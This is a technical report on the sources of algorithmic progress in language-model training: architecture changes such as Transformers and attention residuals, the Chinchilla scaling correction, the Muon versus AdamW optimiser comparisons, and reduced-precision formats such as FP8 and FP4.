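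Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a state of fixed size. An LSTM also has a fixed-size state, but researchers chose linear attention's update rule so that a chip can process a text in large chunks during training. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the plain version loses accuracy because it can't overwrite what the state already holds. Later versions added a rule for editing the state and a trained rate at which each part of it fades. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, has both, and the company alternates three layers of it with one layer of full attention. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* reports that this cut memory use by up to 75 per cent in an experimental model, as one would expect if three layers in four no longer have a growing cache.

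Most of these variants make a model cheaper to run but do little for pretraining on texts of ordinary length. They matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model writes long answers during training.

### Many small gains and one large one

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The paper has gone through several versions, and some commentary still quotes numbers from earlier ones.

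They began with ablations, which means removing one modern component from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. Their model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from normalising the numbers (rescaling them to a standard range) before each part of a layer instead of after it. A better optimiser gave 1.67x, rotary position encoding (a newer way to represent word order) gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

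They then compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a total of 21.7x, but they measured 7.9x. The changes within the Transformer overlap even more. Together they should have given 3.55x over an early Transformer but gave only 1.33x, or 2.7x when the team compared individual training curves instead of fitted ones. The team's explanation, which Byrnes repeats, is that the components suit each other.

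The 7.9x applies at a loss of 5.3, where a model typically gives the right token a probability of about half a per cent. To find out what happens in better models, the team trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to what was left, with C as the training compute in FLOP:

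Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The larger exponent means that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain at any LSTM budget. It grows in proportion to C raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger. (The paper fixes the LSTM's budget and asks how much less the Transformer needs. Fixing the Transformer's budget and asking how much more the LSTM needs would give a larger factor. For a gain that is the same at every scale, the two are equal.)

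The paper reports a gap of 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4. The team extrapolates this to about 77x at 2017 training budgets. It compares that result with the 60x it attributes to Ho and colleagues, though the March 2024 version of the Ho paper has the 7x given above.

The modern and early Transformers had nearly the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), so the newer components seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The same was true of the better optimiser.

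### The Chinchilla correction

Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

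DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that when compute grows tenfold, model size and training data should grow about equally, by a little over three times each. Later researchers traced the error in OpenAI's 2020 estimate to using small models, leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, and starting every run with a warm-up period of the same length, whatever the model's size.

To calculate how much compute the error wasted, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla loss equation is correct and used it to compare the two rules. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget in 2023, Kaplan's rule recommends training a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. The corrected rule recommends about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The smaller model has a lower loss, and the corrected rule would match the larger model's loss with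 1/3.7 of the compute.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the same formula gives almost no difference between the rules, and at 10²¹ the gain is 1.9x. The mistake survived because Kaplan and colleagues' advice was fine at the scale where they were working. The calculation assumes that developers followed their advice, but for many models of that period nobody outside the company knows how the developer chose the split. The 3.7x is therefore the gain for a developer who had been following the old rule.

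### The reconstructed total

At the 2023 budget, the extrapolated gains are 352x for the switch from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, 3.7x for the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6x for everything whose gain doesn't depend on scale. The last factor includes 2x for mixture-of-experts, a figure the team took from other papers. Together, the three factors multiply to about 3,360x over an LSTM.

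Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total is naturally measured by its logarithm. By this measure, the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent and the Chinchilla correction for about 16, or about 88 per cent together. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000x. Better data, better tokenisers, many small untested changes or an error in the exponents could each explain the difference.

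At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the algorithmic improvements together give a gain of only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years. Over the decade, algorithmic progress was therefore fairly slow for a university group with a few chips and very fast for the companies with the largest budgets, even though both used largely the same published methods.

### Progress relative to what?

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method the researcher compares against. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last, and changes nothing else. They assume mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2x gain over a dense Transformer.

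The compute-equivalent gain of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because each training run is larger than the last and the Transformer's advantage grows with size. Their gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2x. Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster who uses the LSTM as the reference will see exponential progress in algorithms, even though the developer has invented nothing since the first model in the series.

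Byrnes had this effect in mind when he disputed the figure of 3x a year. If he is right, the measured rate will fall when developers stop increasing their spending. A rate measured against an old method also doesn't guarantee any gain over current models.

The example is slightly oversimplified. If Forethought's sources are right that mixture-of-experts saves more at larger scale, the second growth rate is also above zero. That would strengthen the case that most gains depend on scale, but it would also mean the paper's total is too low.

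### How far to trust the extrapolation

By the usual formula, the largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so the 352x figure comes from extrapolating two lines across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute.

A small error in the slopes becomes a very large one at that distance. The team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17x to 2.16 million when they kept the fitted coefficient fixed instead. The first test is fairer because it doesn't change results that the team measured. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much safer than the 3,360x figure.

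The comparison may also underrate the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers well, but the team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs and admits that better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the comparison could underrate Transformers, because they are supposed to be especially good at using distant text and all the models worked with sequences of just 128 tokens.

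The team ran no experiments on data. It relied on another group's comparison to judge that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though that group claimed 10x for its own new dataset. The analysis also stops at 2023, so it leaves out the recent growth of reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that gains from reinforcement learning also depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it. But it notes that nobody has measured this cleanly.

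### Compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations

Sanderson and colleagues had already proposed distinguishing compute-independent innovations, which help about equally at all scales, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm at small scale but pay off in large runs. People sometimes credit this distinction to Epoch AI because its newsletter published a guest post about it, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors.

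They class the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent, and rotary encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent. Josephson agrees with Gundlach and colleagues that compute-dependent innovations matter more, and guesses that they account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain.

The experiments behind the distinction are much weaker than the idea. The team trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, which are too close in size to reveal much about scaling. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster attention program are labelled as giving a steady gain, but together they gave 3.5x in the smaller model and only 1.8x in the larger one. Multi-query attention rose from 0.67x in the smaller model to 0.93x in the larger one, and sparse attention rose from 0.52x to 0.96x. Both stayed below 1x, so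 neither helped at either size.

Even those last two figures look wrong. In the paper's table, both methods end with a lower loss than the 110-million-parameter baseline. They must therefore have reached the baseline's loss within the same number of steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1x. The distinction is still useful, but Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence for it.

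### Savings in recent models

Developers have kept changing the architecture since 2023, and a few have published figures for how much the changes saved. Almost all of these figures are the developers' own measurements.

One popular target is the residual connection, the path that carries information from layer to layer. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes any single layer's contribution in a deep network. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Moonshot, replaces the total with attention over the outputs of earlier layers, so that each layer can draw on them selectively. To reduce overhead, another version groups the layers into blocks and attends to one summary per block.

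According to a blog summary, also titled *Attention Residuals*, the block version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute, and it slowed training by less than 4 per cent. Moonshot fitted scaling laws to five model sizes and got exponents of 0.058 for the block version and 0.057 for the ordinary one. If that holds at larger scale, the gain is nearly constant, unlike the Transformer's.

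According to Sebastian Raschka's page on *attention residuals*, Moonshot also ran a larger comparison. It trained two models with 48 billion parameters from scratch on about 1.4 trillion tokens each, one with ordinary connections and one with the block version. The block version did as well or better on every benchmark Moonshot reported. This is good evidence by the standards of the field, because the two models differed only in their connections.

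Other teams' experience is mixed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that another developer adopted the block version for its own mixture-of-experts model. But *DepthBench* (2026), which tested how much models improve when made deeper, found that extra depth helped the block version less clearly than the full one. In the early layers, the network put almost no weight on the outputs of recent layers and kept drawing on the original token vectors. The same study found a similar loss of benefit in the residual connections that DeepSeek uses in V4, which carry several parallel streams between layers and restrict how the streams mix so that signals can't grow out of control in a deep network. In both cases, the version that is practical to train may have lost some of the original idea's advantages.

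Moonshot claims a larger improvement for Kimi K3 as a whole, about 2.5x in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2. K2 already had a very sparse mixture of experts and latent attention, so the 2.5x comes on top of those. It includes gains from attention residuals, Kimi Delta Attention, a still sparser mixture of experts, and better training methods and data, but Moonshot's summary doesn't break down the figure by source. The two models came out about a year apart, so the figure is near the low end of the yearly estimates in the previous section, even though Moonshot has no reason to understate it.

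### What a small experiment can miss

Most researchers test a new architecture on a small model because that is all they can afford, and even large companies start with small models. If the best ideas show their advantage only at scale, researchers will reject some of them after these tests. Sanderson and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes, so a team that compared the two only at those sizes would have chosen the LSTM.

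*Review Residuals* (2026) tests another change to residual connections, on a much smaller scale. At 60 million parameters the new version was worse than the ordinary one. At 590 million it was better by a statistically significant margin, and at 1 billion its loss was lower by about 0.016. The last result comes from three runs and narrowly misses significance, and the effect is under 1 per cent of the loss, so it might disappear in a large model. But a researcher who tested the change only at 60 million parameters would have had no reason to try it on larger models.

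Small tests can also be too optimistic. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helped when compute was limited but stopped helping as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Results can also depend on how much text a model is trained on for its size. In *Complex KDA* (2026), small models with recurrent layers like Moonshot's lost some of their lead over the Transformer when both were trained on far more text than is optimal for their size, although the fitted scaling exponents didn't clearly show this.

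Josephson thinks this gives an advantage to companies with a lot of compute, because they can both find and use innovations that depend on it. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though very few people can run experiments at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" now means something different at the leading companies. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small compared with a frontier training run, but it is far beyond what most academics can afford and is probably large enough to show whether a gain grows with scale.

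Forethought adds that scale makes these innovations easier to spot. Even a clumsy Transformer built in 2026 would beat an LSTM by a huge margin, so somebody would very likely have noticed the advantage by now. For a researcher with a new architecture and a modest budget, whether the gain grows with model size is therefore more informative than how large it is. A 1.1x gain that rises steadily over four model sizes could be worth far more to a frontier developer than a 2x gain measured at only one size.

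## Optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that training uses to update a model's parameters. A better one reaches the same loss in fewer steps, which saves compute without changing the model's design. For nearly ten years almost every developer of language models used Adam or its close variant AdamW. Since 2025 some of the largest training runs have used a newer optimiser called Muon. Estimates of the compute it saves range from about a tenth to about a half.

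### From gradient descent to Adam

At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text. Training then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if a given parameter increased. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η × g

Here w is the parameter, g is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The batch is a random sample of the training data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

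The gradient from a single batch is noisy. Gradients also differ greatly in size between different parts of a network, so a learning rate that suits one parameter can be much too large for another. Adam deals with both problems by keeping two running averages for each parameter. In the AdamW version, the rule is:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

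The first average, m, is the momentum, which smooths out noise by combining gradients from many recent batches. β₁ (often 0.9) sets how slowly old gradients fade from this average. The second average, v, tracks the typical squared size of the gradient. Dividing by √v gives a parameter with tiny gradients about the same step size as one with huge gradients. If a gradient keeps flipping between +1 and −1, m stays near 0 while v stays near 1, so the parameter hardly moves. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls each parameter towards zero at a rate set by λ, which stops the weights from growing too large.

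In the small Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the advantage of Adam over SGD stayed about the same as compute increased.

### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Adam treats each parameter separately, but most of a Transformer's parameters belong to matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. The gradients within a matrix are related, and matrix optimisers use these relationships.

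For each gradient matrix G, Shampoo keeps a running average L of GGᵀ, which tracks how the rows vary together, and a running average R of GᵀG, which does the same for the columns. The update is L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4), which shrinks the gradient in directions where it has been large and enlarges it in the others. SOAP uses the same two averages to find the main directions of variation, rotates the gradient so that those directions become the axes, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. Both methods need more memory than AdamW, and their matrix calculations can become unstable. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, points out that Shampoo without the running averages gives exactly the update that Muon approximates.

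Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 from outside the large laboratories, skips L and R. For each weight matrix W, it does the following at every step:

1. It adds the new gradient to a momentum matrix M, which retains most of the previous gradients.
2. It orthogonalises M, meaning that it replaces M with a matrix O that has the same directions but stretches all of them equally.
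3. It subtracts O, multiplied by the learning rate, from W.

For example, suppose M has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying M by the vector (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so M stretches that direction by a factor of 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), a factor of 1. These factors are the singular values of M. If the optimiser subtracted M itself, the layer's response to (1, 1) would change nine times as much as its response to (1, −1). The second step, orthogonalisation, sets both factors to 1, which gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

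Adam's first step on the same gradient would divide every entry by its own size, giving a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). That matrix stretches (1, 1) by 2 and turns (1, −1) into zero, so the layer would learn nothing about the second pattern. The intuition behind Muon is that it prevents a few dominant directions from taking up most of the learning.

Finding the singular values exactly is slow on modern chips. Muon instead divides M by its overall size to get a matrix X, and then repeats a Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times:

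X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315

This takes only matrix multiplications, which chips do very quickly. Each pass leaves the directions unchanged and changes a singular value x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵. In the example, the two values start at 0.99 and 0.11. They are 0.71 and 0.37 after one pass, 1.11 and 1.05 after two, and 0.70 and 0.75 after five. They never settle at exactly 1, but the ratio between them goes from 9 to 1 to nearly 1 to 1. Moonshot found that ten passes gave a more accurate result but did not produce a better model.

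Muon applies only to matrices inside the network. AdamW still handles the other parameters, including the input token vectors and the output layer.

### Moonshot's claim of a twofold gain

The original Muon lost its advantage as models and training runs grew. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) traced this to weights that kept growing during training, and fixed it by adding AdamW's weight decay. They also found that the entries of the orthogonalised update are smaller for larger matrices, so they multiply the update for a matrix with A rows and B columns by 0.2 × √max(A, B). This makes the update's typical size match AdamW's, so a developer can reuse the learning rate already chosen for AdamW.

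With these changes, the Moonshot team trained five dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 8.9 to 38.9 billion tokens. Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9x.

The curves the team fitted to these results suggest the gain shrinks with scale. Loss scales as compute to the power −0.052 for Muon and −0.054 for AdamW. If compute is in petaflop/s-days, the unit that makes the fitted losses plausible, extending both curves to 10²⁵ FLOP gives a gain of about 1.4x. The exponents are so close that rounding alone would allow anything from roughly 1.1x to 1.7x, so the estimate is weak evidence about large runs.

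Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with about 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. It also trained a copy with AdamW for comparison. At 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon model scored higher than the AdamW model on a coding test (37.2 to 29.3) and a mathematics test (19.8 to 16.1). The two were nearly equal on general knowledge, and the AdamW model was ahead on one reasoning test.

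Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with MuonClip, a variant of Muon with an addition that keeps training stable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss, and that Zhipu AI and DeepSeek adopted Muon for GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. These companies evidently trusted Muon enough to risk a very expensive run on it. But to measure the gain at that scale, a developer would have to train the same model again with AdamW.

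### Why announced speed-ups shrink

Muon is one of many optimisers whose inventors claimed to halve the compute needed for training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list seven others with a claimed speed-up of 2x and one with 3x. They tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and none sped up training by more than about 1.4x.

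The most common problem was a baseline with poorly tuned hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Many papers had compared their new optimiser with AdamW using settings from GPT-3's published recipe, including a learning rate that was too low for a model of about 100 million parameters. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW about twice as fast, so a new optimiser could show a 2x gain without being any better than properly tuned AdamW.

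To avoid this, the team tuned every optimiser separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the change if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. Using the same settings for every optimiser would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, which uses less memory.

Such precision matters because, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 per cent difference in loss equals a 40 per cent difference in compute. Slightly poor settings can therefore create or hide the whole gain from a new optimiser. Moonshot's result is less open to this objection than most, because the team searched for good AdamW settings and then used them for Muon too.

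#### Comparing before training has finished

Developers normally raise the learning rate at the start of training, hold it high or lower it gradually, and bring it close to zero by the end. While the rate is high, each step overshoots a little and the loss stays above what the model could reach. Part of the improvement appears only when the rate falls, and some optimisers benefit more from this than others. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during this phase, so the optimiser that was ahead halfway through sometimes finished behind.

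Moonshot has been criticised for comparing intermediate checkpoints. According to its published schedule, the learning rate at 1.2 trillion tokens was still almost 90 per cent of its peak, so Moonlight's lead over the same model trained with AdamW might have shrunk or grown by the end of training.

Muon in particular may look best early on. Orthogonalisation keeps the update the same size however small the gradient becomes, so Muon can keep overshooting when the model is close to a good solution. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) uses this to explain why Muon is typically fast only early in training, and suggests switching to AdamW later.

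#### Testing only small models

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the gain from Muon and SOAP fell from 1.3–1.4x in the smallest models to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Nesterov AdamW, which slightly changes AdamW's momentum, did about as well as either. After 193 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter models trained with Muon and AdamW had essentially the same average benchmark scores, 66.98 and 67.15. The team's fitted curves predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

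The best optimiser also depended on the length of training. Muon performed best when models were trained on up to about four times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, but SOAP outperformed it in longer runs.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reached a different ranking after training 2,900 models with 124 to 720 million parameters. At 720 million, trained on up to 48 billion tokens, the best were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, and MARS, which tries to reduce gradient noise. SOAP beat AdamW in short runs but fell behind in long ones. Muon with weight decay performed consistently well but didn't lead at that size.

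Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with small batches, where gradients are noisy and methods that average out noise have an advantage. Wen and colleagues also think the other team's learning rates were too low in the larger models. This disagreement between two careful studies is a reason to distrust a ranking from a single set-up.

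#### Ignoring the time each step takes

A method that needs 30 per cent fewer steps saves no time if each step takes 50 per cent longer. Muon adds computation to each step by orthogonalising matrices. For a square matrix of width n, this takes about 30n³ operations with five passes, while the ordinary training calculations take about 6n² operations per token. Muon's overhead relative to ordinary training is therefore about 5n divided by the number of tokens in the batch.

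Meta's Llama 3 405B had a width of 16,384 and used batches of 16 million tokens, so the formula gives an overhead of 0.5 per cent. *Dion* (2025) cites the same figure but warns that this assumes no work is duplicated. In a large run the matrices are spread across many chips. Moonshot's software repeated some of the orthogonalisation on several chips, but Moonshot reports no noticeable slowdown in its cluster.

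Muon's overhead is large when batches are small. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters on a single chip, with only 4,096 tokens per batch. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the same amount of text every time, but its optimiser calculations took up 56 to 63 per cent of the training time. When both had equal time, AdamW's loss, averaged over the run, was 3 to 7 per cent lower. The team used unoptimised code and rightly warns against applying this result to large models.

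But the problem can persist in larger models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares the two optimisers on image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its per-step advantage across that range, but its extra computation and communication cancelled some or all of that advantage in actual training time.

### Carrying hyperparameters to larger models

Training a frontier model dozens of times to tune it is too expensive, so developers tune a small model and use a rule to predict the right settings for the large one. If the rule works better for one optimiser than another, a comparison between them at large scale will be unfair, even if both were perfectly tuned at small scale.

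The best-known set of rules is μP (maximal update parametrisation), which aims to make each step change a layer's output by about the same amount whatever the layer's width. Each output is a sum over all the inputs, so a layer that is twice as wide adds up twice as many terms. Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, and these changes mostly push the output in the same direction. Doubling the width therefore doubles the change in the output, so the developer has to halve the learning rate. Muon already fixes how much its update can stretch a vector, so for a square matrix its learning rate should stay the same. A developer who applied Adam's rule to Muon would make its steps too small in large models.

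Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derived such rules for several matrix optimisers. They tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million parameters and used the rules to scale up to 1.4 billion, with 20 training tokens per parameter. They also made weight decay inversely proportional to width, which improved results for every optimiser they tested.

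With the right rules for scaling their settings, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a gain of about 1.4x at every model size. When the team left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged as models grew, the gain quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by the rule that works for AdamW, the gain fell below 1.1x at 1.4 billion parameters. The decline that Wen and colleagues measured could therefore have come from their choice of settings rather than from Muon itself.

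Wen and colleagues chose their settings for 1.2 billion parameters by extrapolating a curve fitted to the best values at 12 combinations of model size and training length. A full search at that size showed that the predicted AdamW settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, the study underestimated Muon's gain. Qiu and colleagues used small batches, which should put Muon at a disadvantage, but they also left out the compute used for orthogonalisation, which makes Muon's gain look larger. The true gain at about 1 billion parameters is probably between 1.1x and 1.4x.

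### Larger runs in 2026

Khona and colleagues made the comparison at a much larger scale. They trained one mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens, and another with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) on 1 trillion. Each run took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than 100 times the compute of Moonshot's largest scaling experiment but only about 1/200 of the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

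At equal batch size, the 30-billion-parameter model had a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW. The Muon version scored 58.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 54.5 for the AdamW version, and averaged 82.5 against 79.7 in mathematics. Their coding averages were the same. The AdamW baseline was NVIDIA's recipe for one of its own released models, so it was probably not badly undertuned. The paper doesn't convert the difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain. It set Muon's learning rate with Moonshot's method, which matches the size of the two optimisers' updates. Qiu and colleagues consider this method incorrect for scaling up, so Muon may have had room to improve.

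The clearest advantage was with large batches. A bigger batch lets a developer divide each step among more chips and finish sooner, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each step adds little, and AdamW's results get worse. The 72-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with Muon and batches of 50 million tokens than with AdamW and batches of 25 million. The Muon version averaged higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). In other tests, Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens. A compute-equivalent gain measured at one batch size doesn't include this benefit, which could shorten a training run by weeks if the developer has enough chips.

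However, a lower loss after pretraining doesn't guarantee a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, beyond a certain amount of pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. The reversal came at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters in larger models, which is worrying for frontier developers because they fine-tune nearly everything they release.

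Moonshot's results suggest that part of Muon's advantage over AdamW may depend on using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning. After 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the Moonlight model that used Muon in both stages scored 55.7 on MMLU, against 52.0 for the one that used AdamW in both. When the team pretrained with Muon and fine-tuned with AdamW, the score fell to 50.2.

### When an optimiser gain counts as AGI-bottleneck work

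A claimed gain should first hold up against AdamW tuned as carefully as the new method, with both runs trained to the end of their schedules. Muon still beats AdamW under these conditions, but its speedup falls from the claimed 2x to 1.4x or less. Sophia, also claimed to be 2x faster, gave no significant gain in Wen and colleagues' models below 500 million parameters.

The gain should also hold at several model sizes, with the hyperparameters set by a sound rule at each size. Researchers still dispute whether Muon's gain does, but NVIDIA's runs make it unlikely that the gain vanishes at as small a model size as Wen and colleagues' curves predict.

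The method also has to save time on real hardware, with the batch sizes and number of chips a large developer would use. Timings from a single chip are little help because they overstate the time orthogonalisation takes and leave out communication between chips.

Finally, a developer should have used the optimiser in a frontier-scale run. Several companies have now used Muon in such runs, which puts it well ahead of most of its rivals and makes it a clear case of AGI-bottleneck work. The size of its gain at that scale is still unknown, and a forecaster would do better to assume about 1.4x than the 2x in Moonshot's abstract.

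## Reduced-precision training

Reduced-precision training stores and multiplies numbers with fewer bits, so a chip can do more multiplications per second and has less data to move. Around 2020 most developers trained large language models with 16 bits per number. In 2024 DeepSeek used 8 bits for much of the arithmetic in training its V3 model, and in 2026 NVIDIA released a 550-billion-parameter model that it had pretrained mostly with 4 bits.

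Training in lower precision saves chip-hours and money because each operation runs faster. Unlike a better architecture or optimiser, it doesn't reduce the FLOP a model needs to reach a given loss. Rounding errors usually increase that FLOP slightly, so the compute-equivalent gain is just under 1.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa gives the position between that power and the next one. For example, 2.4 is 1.2 × 2¹, so the exponent holds the 1 and the mantissa holds the 0.2. In binary, 0.2 has infinitely many digits, so every format has to round it:

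| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | 2.4 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 2.4000001 | 0.000004% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 2.40625 | 0.26% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 4.2% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 17% |

The exponent bits determine the range. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it covers the same range, from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, but with only two or three correct decimal digits. The E4M3 form of FP8 has a maximum of 448. FP4 has eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Few of the numbers in a network fit that range unscaled, so software divides a group of them by a shared scale factor before rounding, and the chip multiplies the result by that factor afterwards.

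### Why the whole run speeds up by less

A circuit that multiplies numbers with short mantissas is much smaller than one for long mantissas, so a designer can fit more of them on a chip. Shorter numbers also use less memory and less bandwidth between chips. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that the peak speed of FP8 multiplication on the company's Blackwell chips is twice that of BF16. The peak speed of FP4 is four times that of BF16 on the GB200 and six times on the later GB300.

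Those factors apply only to matrix multiplications in the chosen format. Linear layers do most of the multiplying, but NVIDIA left about 15 per cent of them in 16 or 32 bits, along with the attention calculation, normalisation and embeddings. If a BF16 run spends 80 per cent of its time on linear layers, putting them all in FP4 on a GB200 would cut the run to 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of its original time, a speed-up of 2.5x. With 15 per cent of them still in BF16, the speed-up would be about 2x. Infinitely fast FP4 arithmetic in every linear layer would still give only 5x.

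Memory use also falls proportionally less than the bit width. In NVIDIA's recipe, the optimiser keeps an FP32 copy of every parameter, its gradient and (for Adam) its two running averages, which takes 16 bytes per parameter. Replacing a 2-byte working copy with a 4-bit one therefore saves only about 8 per cent of the total. The savings can be larger for activations, the intermediate results kept for the backward pass. Some of the traffic between chips also stayed in BF16.

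NVIDIA's paper gives no measured speed for a training run. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), however, the company reports that a four-bit version of a finished model produced 2.43 times as much output as the BF16 version on the same workload. Running a model has different bottlenecks from training one, but this gain falls short of the fourfold peak by about as much as the calculation above suggests.

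### What goes wrong and how developers fix it

Many gradients are tiny, and FP16, an older 16-bit format with five exponent bits, has no positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ therefore becomes zero and has no effect on the parameter. In 2018, researchers at NVIDIA and Baidu addressed this with loss scaling, in the paper that introduced mixed-precision training, which does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps the main copy of the parameters in 32. Loss scaling means multiplying the loss by a constant such as 1,024 before computing the gradients. This makes every gradient 1,024 times larger, so 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold. The optimiser then divides the gradients by 1,024 before it updates the parameters. BF16 has a wide enough range that developers rarely need loss scaling with it.

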